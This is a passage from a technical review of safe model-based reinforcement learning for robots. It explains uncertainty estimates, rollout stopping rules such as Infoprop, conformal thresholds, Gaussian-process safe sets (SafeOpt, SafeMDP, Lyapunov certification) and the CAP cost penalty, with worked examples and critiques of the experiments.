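which is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same distribution, the two parts cancel, however noisy that distribution is. Seo and colleagues chose order 2 because the integrals then have an exact formula for Gaussian predictions, which avoids slow sampling. The score levels off once the predictions no longer overlap. With three equally noisy networks it cannot exceed log 3 ≈ 1.1, so it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than it ranks the unfamiliar ones.

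Seo and colleagues compared these scores in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. A safety filter intervened when the predicted danger or the uncertainty was too high. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 runs failed. The failure rate was 20% with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, 18% with the variance of the means and 25% with the largest predicted standard deviation. But 28% of runs were unfinished with the variance of the means, compared with 8% with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. In this test, separating out the noise mainly reduced unnecessary caution.

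Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well six scores ranked predictions by their true error. On data from other policies in two simulated robot tasks, the total standard deviation had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.79, and the largest predicted standard deviation had 0.78 and 0.71. The correlations for a divergence between one randomly chosen network and the rest were only 0.03 and 0.11. When Frauenknecht and colleagues tried that score in their 2024 algorithm, learning failed. Lu and colleagues used simulators without noise, so their comparison cannot measure the harm of mistaking noise for model uncertainty. They also found that scores based on a maximum change considerably as networks are added, which makes a threshold harder to reuse with an ensemble of a different size.

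### One network instead of several

Evidential regression tries to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from a single network, which saves the cost of training and running an ensemble. Instead of one mean and one variance, the network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances. It does so with four numbers: a predicted mean γ, and ν, α and β, which determine

noise variance = β/(α − 1), and epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

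The number ν acts like a count of the observations that support the prediction. A noise variance of 0.02 m² with ν = 1/3 gives an epistemic variance of 0.06 m², the same split that the ensemble gave in the dusty corner.

The weakness is that the data do not determine the split between noise and ignorance. The likelihood of an observed outcome depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. A network can therefore lower ν and adjust β to fit every observation equally well, while attributing less of the variance to noise and more to ignorance. The split has to be determined by an extra term in the training objective, which typically penalises a high ν where errors are large. This term acts only on the training data, so nothing forces ν to be low on unfamiliar inputs, where a low value matters most.

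### Carrying uncertainty along a rollout

These scores describe one step, but a plan covers many. Chua and colleagues use trajectory sampling, which simulates copies of the system, called particles. At each step, the method draws each particle's next state from one network's predicted distribution. One variant, which later methods mostly adopted, chooses a network at random for each particle at every step. The other keeps each particle on its initial network for the whole rollout.

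The choice matters because ignorance persists from step to step, whereas noise does not. Suppose the floor makes the car drift sideways by the same amount every step, and three networks predict that this drift is −1, 0 and +1 cm, with no noise. If each particle keeps its network, the particles end up at −100, 0 and +100 cm after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 82 cm. If each particle picks a new network every step, the errors largely cancel and the standard deviation is only 8 cm, which understates the uncertainty about a constant drift.

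Picking a new network at every step therefore understates how far a persistent error could take the car. It also adds random variation that the real car would not show, and a policy trained on these rollouts learns to cope with that variation. Keeping the same network throughout each rollout avoids both problems. The average variance among particles that share a network then measures noise, and the variance between the networks' average positions measures model uncertainty.

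### Stopping where the model is uncertain

Another approach, MACURA (Frauenknecht et al., 2024), uses the model only where the networks agree. A rollout ends when it leaves the certain region, which is the set of states where the networks' pairwise divergence stays below a threshold κ under the current policy. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the gap between predicted and real return depends on the model's worst error inside this region, so a smaller region gives a tighter bound.

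MACURA sets the uncertainty threshold κ from its own data. Every rollout starts from a recorded state, so the uncertainty of its first step shows how uncertain the model normally is near recorded data. The algorithm takes the 95th percentile of these first-step values in each round, averages the percentiles over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a constant that the user tunes. κ falls as the model improves. Fixed thresholds destabilised learning in the paper's tests. MACURA also caps rollouts at 10 steps, because small errors still accumulate where uncertainty is below κ.

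In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) made longer rollouts possible with Infoprop. It removes the epistemic uncertainty from each simulated step and keeps a running total of how much that uncertainty has corrupted the rollout. In one dimension, each step works as follows.

1. Combine the networks into one estimate of the real dynamics, giving more weight to those that predict less noise. The noise variance is σ̄² = 1 / [(1/K) Σ_i 1/σ_i²], and the mean is μ̄ = σ̄² · (1/K) Σ_i μ_i/σ_i².
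2. Compute the epistemic variance around that mean, σ_Δ² = (1/K) Σ_i (μ_i − μ̄)².
3. Draw a sample ŝ from one randomly chosen network, as in trajectory sampling.
4. Treat ŝ as a noisy measurement of the real next state. With G = σ̄²/(σ̄² + σ_Δ²), draw the next state from a Gaussian with mean μ̄ + G(ŝ − μ̄) and variance (1 − G)σ̄².
5. Compute the entropy h_t of that Gaussian in bits, after dividing the state into small cells of fixed size. This is the information lost in the step.

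If the networks agree perfectly, G = 1 and the simulated state is the sample. As they disagree more, G approaches 0 and the simulated state keeps less of the sample's deviation. Over many samples, the spread of the simulated states equals the estimated noise σ̄² alone.

In the dusty corner, μ̄ = 1.1 m, σ̄² = 0.013 m², σ_Δ² = 0.07 m² and G = 0.16. A sample of 1.5 m therefore moves the centre of the prediction only to 1.16 m. The simulated stopping distances have a standard deviation of 0.12 m instead of 0.28 m, which puts the true distance of 1.5 m more than three standard deviations away. Used here, Infoprop would make the model dangerously overconfident. The method assumes that the networks neither underestimate noise nor have a noticeable bias, and its stopping rules are there to keep rollouts where this holds. A rollout ends at step t if

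h_t > λ_1, or h_0 + h_1 + … + h_t > λ_2.

The first rule stops a rollout when it leaves the region where the model is certain, and the second stops it when too many small losses have accumulated. With 1 cm cells, a dry-floor prediction loses 1.7 bits and the dusty-corner prediction loses 5.5. If λ_1 = 3 and λ_2 = 20, a rollout stops as soon as it reaches the dusty corner. A rollout that stays on the dry floor stops at the twelfth step, when its total loss exceeds λ_2.

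The paper sets both limits from one-step predictions on the recorded data, separately for each dimension of the state. λ_1 is the 99th percentile of the losses. λ_2 is 100 times the first percentile, so a rollout may lose as much information as 100 of the model's most precise predictions.

To compare Infoprop with trajectory sampling, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a one-dimensional random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random action and a little noise. They trained an ensemble of five tiny networks and simulated 1,000 walks of 100 steps with each method. The trajectory-sampling walks soon spread much more widely than 1,000 real walks, but the Infoprop walks spread only slightly more widely.

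Infoprop also gave useful rollouts of up to 100 steps for the simulated hopping robot, where earlier methods stopped after about 10. But more accurate rollouts did not always produce better policies. Lowering λ_1 to the 97th percentile gave the most accurate data but made learning on the hopping robot unstable. A standard change to the policy learner's networks fixed the instability, so the rollouts were probably not the cause.

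In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter that treats leaving the region of low model uncertainty as a failure. Infoprop alone imposes no constraint on cost.

### Racing the Mini Wheelbot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested Infoprop on hardware using the Mini Wheelbot, the unicycle robot described earlier. Classic linear controllers cannot steer this robot, according to *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025). The robot had to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible, with the policy directly controlling the motor torques.

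To collect the first training data, a person drove the robot around the track by joystick for one minute, using an approximate version of nonlinear model predictive control to keep it upright. The usual loop of driving and retraining then began, without a physics simulator. Because the robot's sensors give only an estimate of the state, the model received a short history of estimates and motor commands as input.

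The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and performed best after 11. It then averaged 0.5 m/s and peaked at 0.97 m/s, while the joystick-driven controller averaged 0.15 m/s and peaked at 0.33 m/s. The robot took fast corners by letting its wheel slip in a controlled way, and this slip is hard to reproduce in a hand-built simulator.

This is impressive for 11 minutes of data, but it was a single training run. The comparison also favors the learned policy, because nobody had designed a controller for this task before and the baseline was the same joystick-driven controller that supplied the first minute of data. The result supports Infoprop's data efficiency, but it is weak evidence about safety because the experiment had no cost budget, only a reward penalty for crashing or leaving the track.

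### From a score to a threshold

Interpreting a score of 0.78 requires a threshold above which uncertainty is too high. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from data, without assuming anything about the distribution of the scores. It requires N calibration scores from data that the model did not train on, and an acceptable rate α of false alarms on familiar data. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

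With 99 held-out scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90. If a new score comes from the same source as the other 99, then, ignoring ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in one of the lowest 90 places, which are below the threshold. An algorithm that flags every score above the threshold raises a false alarm on the other 10% of familiar inputs.

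Small calibration sets limit how low α can be. With 99 scores, the threshold for α = 0.01 is the largest score. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so no finite threshold gives the guarantee.

The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Scores from successive steps of one drive are not exchangeable, because each step depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore reduce each recorded trajectory to one score, a high percentile of the uncertainties along it, and apply the rule to these scores. If they use the 95th percentile and α = 0.1, at least 90% of new trajectories from the same source will have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold.

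In tests on the simulated Dubins car, with training data that contained no failures, the system recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised to 85%.

The 95% is an experimental result that conformal prediction does not guarantee. The calibration data contain only familiar inputs, so the procedure limits only the rate of false alarms, meaning alarms on familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs the system catches depends on whether the score rises on them. Infoprop's λ_1 is also a percentile of recorded scores, but it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms, because those scores come from the networks' training data. The networks tend to disagree less on that data than on new data from the same source.

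## Gaussian-process confidence bounds and growing safe sets

A Gaussian process (GP) can bound a model's error on unfamiliar inputs if the designer makes an assumption about how smooth the true dynamics are. Conformal prediction limits false alarms on familiar inputs but does not provide this bound. With the GP bound, an agent can start from behaviour known to be safe and certify more as data come in.

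### Regression with a Gaussian process

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a prior mean μ_0(z), perhaps from a simulator, where z = (s, a) combines a state and an action. The designer also supplies a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly outcomes at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

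where the length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which outcomes stay similar.

Suppose the agent has recorded outcomes y at N inputs, with noise variance σ_w². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the recorded inputs, k(z) the vector of kernel values between z and each of them, and m the prior mean at the recorded inputs. GP regression gives

μ(z) = μ_0(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − m),

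σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z).

The GP's posterior mean corrects the prior mean using the prior mean's errors on the recorded data, usually giving nearby data the most weight. The standard deviation σ measures only epistemic uncertainty. A model with several state dimensions uses one GP per dimension.

With a single observation at z_1, the matrices become plain numbers. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, the second formula reduces to σ²(z) = 1 − k(z, z_1)²/1.01.

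| Distance from the observation | Kernel value | Share of the observed error that μ corrects | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 ℓ | 0.995 | 99% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 | 87% | 0.48 |
| 1 ℓ | 0.61 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 | 13% | 0.99 |

If the length scale ℓ is 1 m, one braking test removes most of the uncertainty about the floor's grip 10 cm away but little of it 1 m away.

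The uncertainty σ depends on where the agent collected data but not on the observed outcomes y, which do not appear in its formula. Even if the outcomes vary far more than the kernel allows, σ stays just as small unless the designer changes the kernel.

### A bound that holds everywhere at once

To turn σ into a safety guarantee, we need to know how many standard deviations to allow. Vignola and colleagues use the following result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

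|μ_j(z) − f*_j(z)| ≤ β σ_j(z), where β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ))),

for every input z, every one of the d_x state dimensions j, and every episode. It extends a theorem for a single output that Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*.

The guarantee has to cover all inputs at once because an optimiser's search can lead it to inputs where the model is wrong. If the bound held with high probability only at each input separately, a wide enough search could still find an input where it failed. When the uniform bound holds, the error is at most βσ at every input the optimiser could choose.

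The number B is an upper limit on the norm of the prior model's error f* − μ_0 in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that can be built from weighted sums of the kernel. The norm measures how large and how wiggly the error is. With the squared-exponential kernel above, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.3, and one that falls as far over a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 20. Setting B = 1 rules out both functions. The prior model is then never off by more than 1, and its error changes by at most 0.1 over a tenth of a length-scale. The designer has to know B in advance, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds that typical engineering knowledge does not currently yield a value for it.

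The information gain γ is the most that N observations could reduce uncertainty about f*. It equals the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²) over all choices of N inputs. With a noise variance of 0.01, one observation gives a gain of 2.3. A hundred observations at the same input give 4.6, while a hundred at unrelated inputs would give 231. A bounded region contains a limited number of unrelated inputs, so γ grows slowly. For the squared-exponential kernel, Chowdhury and Gopalan give a growth rate of (ln N)^{d+1} for d input dimensions.

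For B = 1, γ = 10, four state dimensions and δ = 0.05, we get

β = 1 + √(2(10 + 1 + ln 80)) ≈ 6.5.

Lowering δ to 0.001 demands much more confidence but raises β only slightly, to about 7.2. A function that takes more data to estimate accurately raises β more, to about 10.5 when γ = 40.

The plausible set of models after episode n contains all the dynamics within this bound:

F_n = { f : |f_j(z) − μ_{n,j}(z)| ≤ β_n σ_{n,j}(z) for all z and j }.

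Wendl and colleagues keep only the models that have been in the plausible set after every episode so far, so the set can never grow. This matters because a later bound can be looser than an earlier one. For example, where σ = 0.80, β = 6.5 allows an error of 5.2, while B = 1 alone limits the error to 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ over all of learning, a policy that is within budget for every model in the set is also within budget in reality. Many planners, including model predictive control, can use such a set, but Vignola and colleagues describe finding its worst model as generally intractable.

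### SafeOpt: certify, test, expand

The problem is simpler when the GP models safety directly instead of the dynamics. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which does this for an agent that repeatedly picks a setting x and measures the result. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe at the start and a Lipschitz constant L that limits how fast the result changes with x. Each round has three steps.

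1. **Certify.** Let l(x) be the lower confidence bound on the safety measurement at x, and h the lowest acceptable value. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some setting x that is already in the safe set.
2. **Choose.** SafeOpt considers two groups of certified settings. One contains settings that might be the best. The other contains settings that would enlarge the safe set if the measurement there came out at its upper bound. It tests whichever setting in the two groups has the widest confidence interval.
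3. **Expand.** The new measurement narrows the intervals, and more settings may pass the first step.

In the original algorithm, the same measurement serves as both reward and safety signal. The car example uses only the safety signal to show how the safe set grows. The car approaches the barrier at speed x, brakes 1 m away, and measures the remaining gap. On the dusty floor, it decelerates at 3 m/s², so the true gap is 1 − x²/6 metres, but the car does not know this formula. Suppose that raising the speed by 1 m/s shrinks the gap by at most 1 m, that 1 m/s is safe, and that testing a speed gives a lower bound 3 cm below the true gap. The car always tests the fastest certified speed.

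| Speed tested | True gap | Lower bound | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 0.83 m | 0.80 m | 1.80 m/s |
| 1.80 m/s | 0.46 m | 0.43 m | 2.23 m/s |
| 2.23 m/s | 0.17 m | 0.14 m | 2.37 m/s |
| 2.37 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.03 m | 2.40 m/s |

The steps shrink as the gap narrows, and expansion stops at 2.41 m/s. The true limit is 2.45 m/s, but the car can't certify the last 0.04 m/s as safe because its measurements are inexact.

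Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and, after a finite number of rounds, finds one whose reward is within ε of the best among settings that can be certified safe by measuring to accuracy ε. Their simulations also show why the second step must include settings that could enlarge the safe set. Safe-UCB, a simpler method that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound on reward, sometimes got stuck because it did not test low-reward settings at the edge of the safe set that would have allowed it to certify better ones. On average, SafeOpt found better settings.

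The original guarantee relies on an older, extremely wide confidence bound. With B = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, its formula gives about 1,150 standard deviations in round 100, compared with about 6.3 from Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for one output. An agent using the older bound would hardly ever expand its safe set, which helps explain why experiments often use a small constant instead.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller, starting from one safe setting. SafeOpt suits this kind of tuning because it treats a whole flight or drive as one measurement. It therefore does not learn how one state leads to the next, and Wendl and colleagues note that such methods are limited to a few parameters.

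### SafeMDP: a way in and a way back

SafeOpt can test any certified setting at once, but a robot has to travel to the place it wants to test. It may have no safe route there, or no safe route back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) address this with SafeMDP, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and a GP models a safety measurement at each. A new state must pass three checks:

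- The lower confidence bound at a state already in the safe set, less an allowance for distance, certifies the new state as safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The agent can return from it to the current safe set through certified states, in any number of steps.

The agent then travels along the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that could enlarge the set.

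Turchetta and colleagues simulated a Mars rover on real terrain data, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. To be cautious, they set the safety threshold at 25°, below the 30° slope that the real rover can climb. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. When they removed the return check, the rover stayed within the slope limit but soon got stuck. When they removed the slope check and kept the return check, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. When the rover ignored which states could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored much less.

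This is good evidence that an agent needs both checks, but the experiment did not test the formal guarantee. The rover used intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations, far narrower than the theorem requires, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration. SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about the terrain's safety, so it does not yet handle errors in a dynamics model.

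### Certifying a region with learned dynamics

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) treat the dynamics as a known prior model plus an unknown error, and fit a GP to the error. The measurements are noisy, but the dynamics have no random noise. A violation means leaving the region of attraction, and there is no cost budget. The region of attraction is a set of states from which the current policy brings the system to a goal state without ever leaving the set. A balancing robot that leaves this region may fall over.

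A Lyapunov function W(s), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, can certify such a region. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate. Suppose W decreases at every step from every state where W ≤ w, except the goal. A trajectory that starts in this region then never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal, much as a marble with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. The condition involves only single steps, so checking it doesn't require simulating long trajectories.

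The next state is uncertain, so the method checks the decrease against an upper bound. If W changes by at most L_W per unit of distance, then with high probability W at the next state is at most

u(s, a) = W(μ(s, a)) + L_W β σ(s, a).

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point in the region, the test is

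u(s, π(s)) < W(s) − [L_W + L_W L_f (1 + L_π)] τ,

where L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the policy change. The subtracted margin covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ changes W(s) by at most L_W τ. It also changes the state and action together by at most (1 + L_π)τ, and therefore W at the next state by at most L_W L_f (1 + L_π)τ.

Suppose W(s) = 0.50, the mean model predicts 0.40 for the next state, βσ = 0.06, and all three constants equal 1. Then u = 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. With τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.03, and the state passes because 0.46 is below 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47. With τ = 0.02, the margin is 0.06, and the same state fails because 0.46 is above 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44, although the model is just as accurate.

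The learning loop resembles SafeOpt.

1. Improve the policy in the mean model, with a penalty where the decrease test fails.
2. Find the largest w for which every grid point with W(s) ≤ w passes the test. This is the certified region.
3. Among the states in the region and the actions available there, keep the pairs with u(s, a) ≤ w, whose next state should also lie in the region. Choose the pair with the widest confidence interval.
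4. Drive the system to that state, using the current policy as a fallback, and try the action.
5. Add the result to the GP and repeat.

An exploratory action may increase W as long as the system stays in the region, because the current policy can then bring it back. This lets the agent try actions it would never take under that policy. The method needs an initial policy that is safe in a small region around the goal.

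Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction, so the best policy for that model applied too little torque, performed poorly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points, a neural network policy performed far better and had a much larger certified stable region, which lay inside the true stable region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

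The experiment used only fifty measurements, but it relaxed the theory by setting β to 2. With this setting, the decrease test holds with high probability at each state separately rather than at all states simultaneously. The method therefore worked with narrower intervals than the theorem requires, but this was shown on one simple system whose main modelling errors were a wrong mass and missing friction.

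The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, a pendulum described by its angle and angular velocity needs 10,000 points, and a system with six state dimensions needs a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

Collecting data is also difficult, because the algorithm assumes that the system can reach the most informative state, which can be anywhere in the region. Wendl and colleagues describe the method as relying on manual resets at every time step. Resets are easy in a simulator, but somebody would have to put a real robot in the chosen position and set it moving at the chosen speed.

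### Why the safe set can stop too early

A safe set can stop growing long before it contains the best behaviour. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle and only its steering angle can be varied. Small angles to the left or right cause a collision, while larger ones take the car safely past on either side. If the car starts with a safe route on the left, it can gradually certify others on the left. To reach the routes on the right, it would have to certify angles that cause a collision, which a correct method never does. The car therefore never tries the routes on the right, even if they are faster.

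*BOATS* (2024) tests SafeOpt on a one-dimensional problem where the safe settings lie between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15, and the best setting is 14. Starting in the first interval, SafeOpt never reaches the second. According to the paper, SafeOpt could have found the best setting if the initial safe set had included points near it.

One variant of SafeOpt also certifies settings as safe directly from the GP's lower bound, so it could in principle certify settings on the far side of a narrow gap. But uncertainty grows quickly with distance from the data. In the one-observation example, σ is 0.80 one length-scale away, so with β = 6.5 the lower bound is 5.2 below the mean.

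*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) describes exploring the connected part of the safe set around the starting point as the best one can hope for. Measurement error may prevent even that. For example, a car that measures to within 3 cm can't cross between two regions joined only by settings with a 2 cm safety margin, because it can't confirm that those settings are safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a poor initial set combined with cautious exploration can leave the algorithm stuck at the best point of the region it has already explored.

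The Lyapunov method is limited in a related way because its certified region must have the form W(s) ≤ w. A poorly chosen W can therefore exclude safe states even when the dynamics are fully known.

An agent can cross a gap between safe regions if it can interrupt an unsafe attempt in time. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt with this idea. The algorithm first explores the initial safe region, then learns the states from which its safe controllers can recover the system. It then tries controllers from anywhere in the parameter space and switches to a safe one when the system nears the edge of those states. The car could try a route on the right in the same way, provided it can still brake or turn back if the attempt goes wrong.

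On a real Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that tolerated failures found a similar controller in both of its runs, one with 28 trials and 10 failures, the other with 18 trials and 7 failures. GoSafe needed more than 120 trials, including 100 to learn where it could recover. Its guarantee of finding the best controller holds only if that controller keeps the system in states from which a known safe controller can recover. Otherwise, GoSafe interrupts the best controller every time.

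## Adding an uncertainty penalty to predicted cost

To keep a policy's cost within its limit under every plausible model, a planner has to find the model under which that cost is highest, which is generally intractable. It takes less computation to plan in a single learned model and add a penalty to the predicted cost wherever that model may be wrong.

### Deriving the penalty

Two letters change meaning here. In the Gaussian-process bounds, γ was the information gain and β a number of standard deviations. Now γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that

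J_c(π, f) = E[ c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + γ² c(s_2, a_2) + … ],

and β is the scale of future cost, the most by which expected future cost can differ between two states. With discounting, the simulation lemma becomes

J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π, μ) + γβ · E[ Σ_t γ^t D(s_t, a_t) ],

where D is the model's one-step error and the average runs over what π does in the model. The extra γ appears because an error at one step can affect costs only from the next step on.

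Nobody knows D, but suppose that some function u(s, a) is at least as large as D everywhere. Putting u in place of D and collecting the terms gives

J_c(π, f*) ≤ E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + γβ u(s_t, a_t) ) ].

The right-hand side is the cost the model predicts if the cost function is c + γβu instead of c. A policy that keeps this inflated cost within d therefore keeps the real cost within d.

As with the Gaussian-process bound, this protects against model exploitation only if u bounds the error everywhere.

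In an earlier example, the model missed a 5% chance of a skid that would leave the car against the barrier for 20 steps, which added 1 to the real expected cost. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is also 1 if u = 0.05 at that step and β = 20. With a budget of 1, the planner can then choose this route only if the predicted cost is zero and u is zero at every other step.

### How large a guaranteed penalty is

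When there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can obtain u by counting. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following choice bounds the error everywhere:

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. For 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 20,480 ≈ 9.9. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, future cost lies between 0 and 100, so β = 100 and γβ = 99.

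| Visits to each state–action pair | u | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 9 |
| 780,000 | 0.010 | 1 |

Even after 10,000 visits to every state-action pair, the penalty for one step is nine times the highest possible cost of a step, so no policy would satisfy a useful cost budget. The penalty is this large because it is calculated as if every possible error sent the agent from the best state to the worst one at every step.

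Extending the guarantee to all of training requires a comparatively small increase in u. If the agent will run K policies, replacing δ with δ/K covers all of them, and for K = 30 this raises u by 16%.

### CAP: a smaller penalty with feedback

The paper's practical algorithm, CAP, replaces γβu with κu, where u is now a heuristic uncertainty score and κ is a scale that changes during training. For ordinary state measurements, CAP trains a probabilistic ensemble of five networks and uses the largest predicted standard deviation as u. This score also rises with noise, as it did on the gravel strip. For camera images, CAP uses a latent world model called PlaNet and measures how much five extra networks differ in their predictions of the next internal state.

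CAP plans with the constrained cross-entropy method, which searches for action sequences that earn high reward while keeping the inflated cost within budget.

1. Draw 500 sequences of 30 actions from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence in the model, and add up its reward and its penalised cost.
3. Count the sequences whose penalised cost is within budget. If there are at least 50, keep the 50 of them with the highest reward. Otherwise, keep the 50 with the lowest penalised cost, whatever their reward.
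4. Fit a new Gaussian to the 50 sequences and draw the next 500 from it.
5. After five rounds, use the mean of the last Gaussian as the plan.

The switch in the third step lets the search start from a distribution in which every sequence exceeds the cost budget. The search first reduces cost, then optimizes reward once enough sequences are within budget. The average computed in the last step can be unsafe even when the plans being averaged are safe. For example, if half of the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. Repeated rounds usually settle on one side, but the method does not check whether the final mean is safe.

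After each episode, CAP compares the real cost with the budget and updates the scale:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The cost J_c comes from that single episode when the agent can't compute it exactly. An episode over budget raises κ and makes the next plan more cautious, while an episode under budget lowers it.

### What the experiments show about CAP

The first test of CAP used the 100 random gridworlds mentioned earlier. Each had 64 squares and four directions of movement, and a move went in a random direction 20% of the time. An exact solver replaced the cross-entropy search. Training in each world lasted 30 rounds, each of which involved collecting 500 steps and computing a new policy. None of CAP's policies had an expected cost above the limit, and CAP earned nearly as much reward as the best policy within the limit. With no penalty, an average of 10.2 policies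 per world exceeded the limit. Fixed penalty scales of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 reduced that number to 6.0, 2.2 and 0.7.

This is a good result for the heuristic, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the penalty used was much smaller than the one that carries the theorem's guarantee. The gridworld penalty was κ/√n. The guarantee corresponds to κ ≈ 880, while CAP starts from κ = 10 and halves it until some policy meets the inflated budget.

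The count of zero probably leaves out the first round. According to the paper's appendix, the first policy is not guaranteed to be safe, and on average the first policies earned more reward than the best policy within budget. That is possible only if some of them exceeded the budget.

The larger tests used two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot earns reward for running forward, and its cost is its speed, with a limit of 152 per episode. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track from above and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids, with a limit of 0 per episode. The table compares CAP with versions that kept κ fixed, after 100 episodes of HalfCheetah and 200 of Car-Racing. A violation here is an episode whose cost exceeds the limit.

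| Scale κ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | HalfCheetah violations | Car-Racing return | Car-Racing violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP reached a return of 1,456 in 100,000 steps. The best model-free methods needed a million steps for similar returns and had 108 and 203 violations in that time. They had none in the first 100,000 steps because they hadn't yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

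On Car-Racing, three model-free methods had between 101 and 196 violations in the same 200,000 steps. The method with 101 had learned to stand still. CAP had slightly fewer violations, 93, and learned to drive, but its car still skidded in nearly half of its episodes.

### Feedback arrives after the harm

The adaptive rule raises κ only after an episode has gone over budget. This is tolerable if going over budget means a few extra seconds above a speed limit, but too late if it means a broken robot.

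The rule also pushes the average cost towards the budget, d. Apart from the effect of the cut-off at zero, the change in κ over many episodes is α times the sum of the differences between each episode's cost and d. If κ settles at a positive value, the average difference must shrink to zero, so the average cost ends up at the budget with no safety margin, and random variation puts some episodes above it.

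With a budget of zero, κ can never fall, because no episode costs less than zero. In Car-Racing, it started at 0.1 and rose only when the car skidded. Fixing κ at 1 led to a third as many violations, but also to much less driving. On HalfCheetah, a fixed κ of 1 was also safer than the adaptive κ but earned less reward. The CAP paper concludes that adapting κ strikes a better balance than any fixed value, which is fair if more violations are acceptable in exchange for more reward. For safety during training, the results favour starting with a large κ and lowering it slowly.

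The theorem covers only a fixed bound u that holds everywhere, so it doesn't apply to a scale that the algorithm lowers whenever the last episode went well.

### SPiDR: penalising disagreement between simulators

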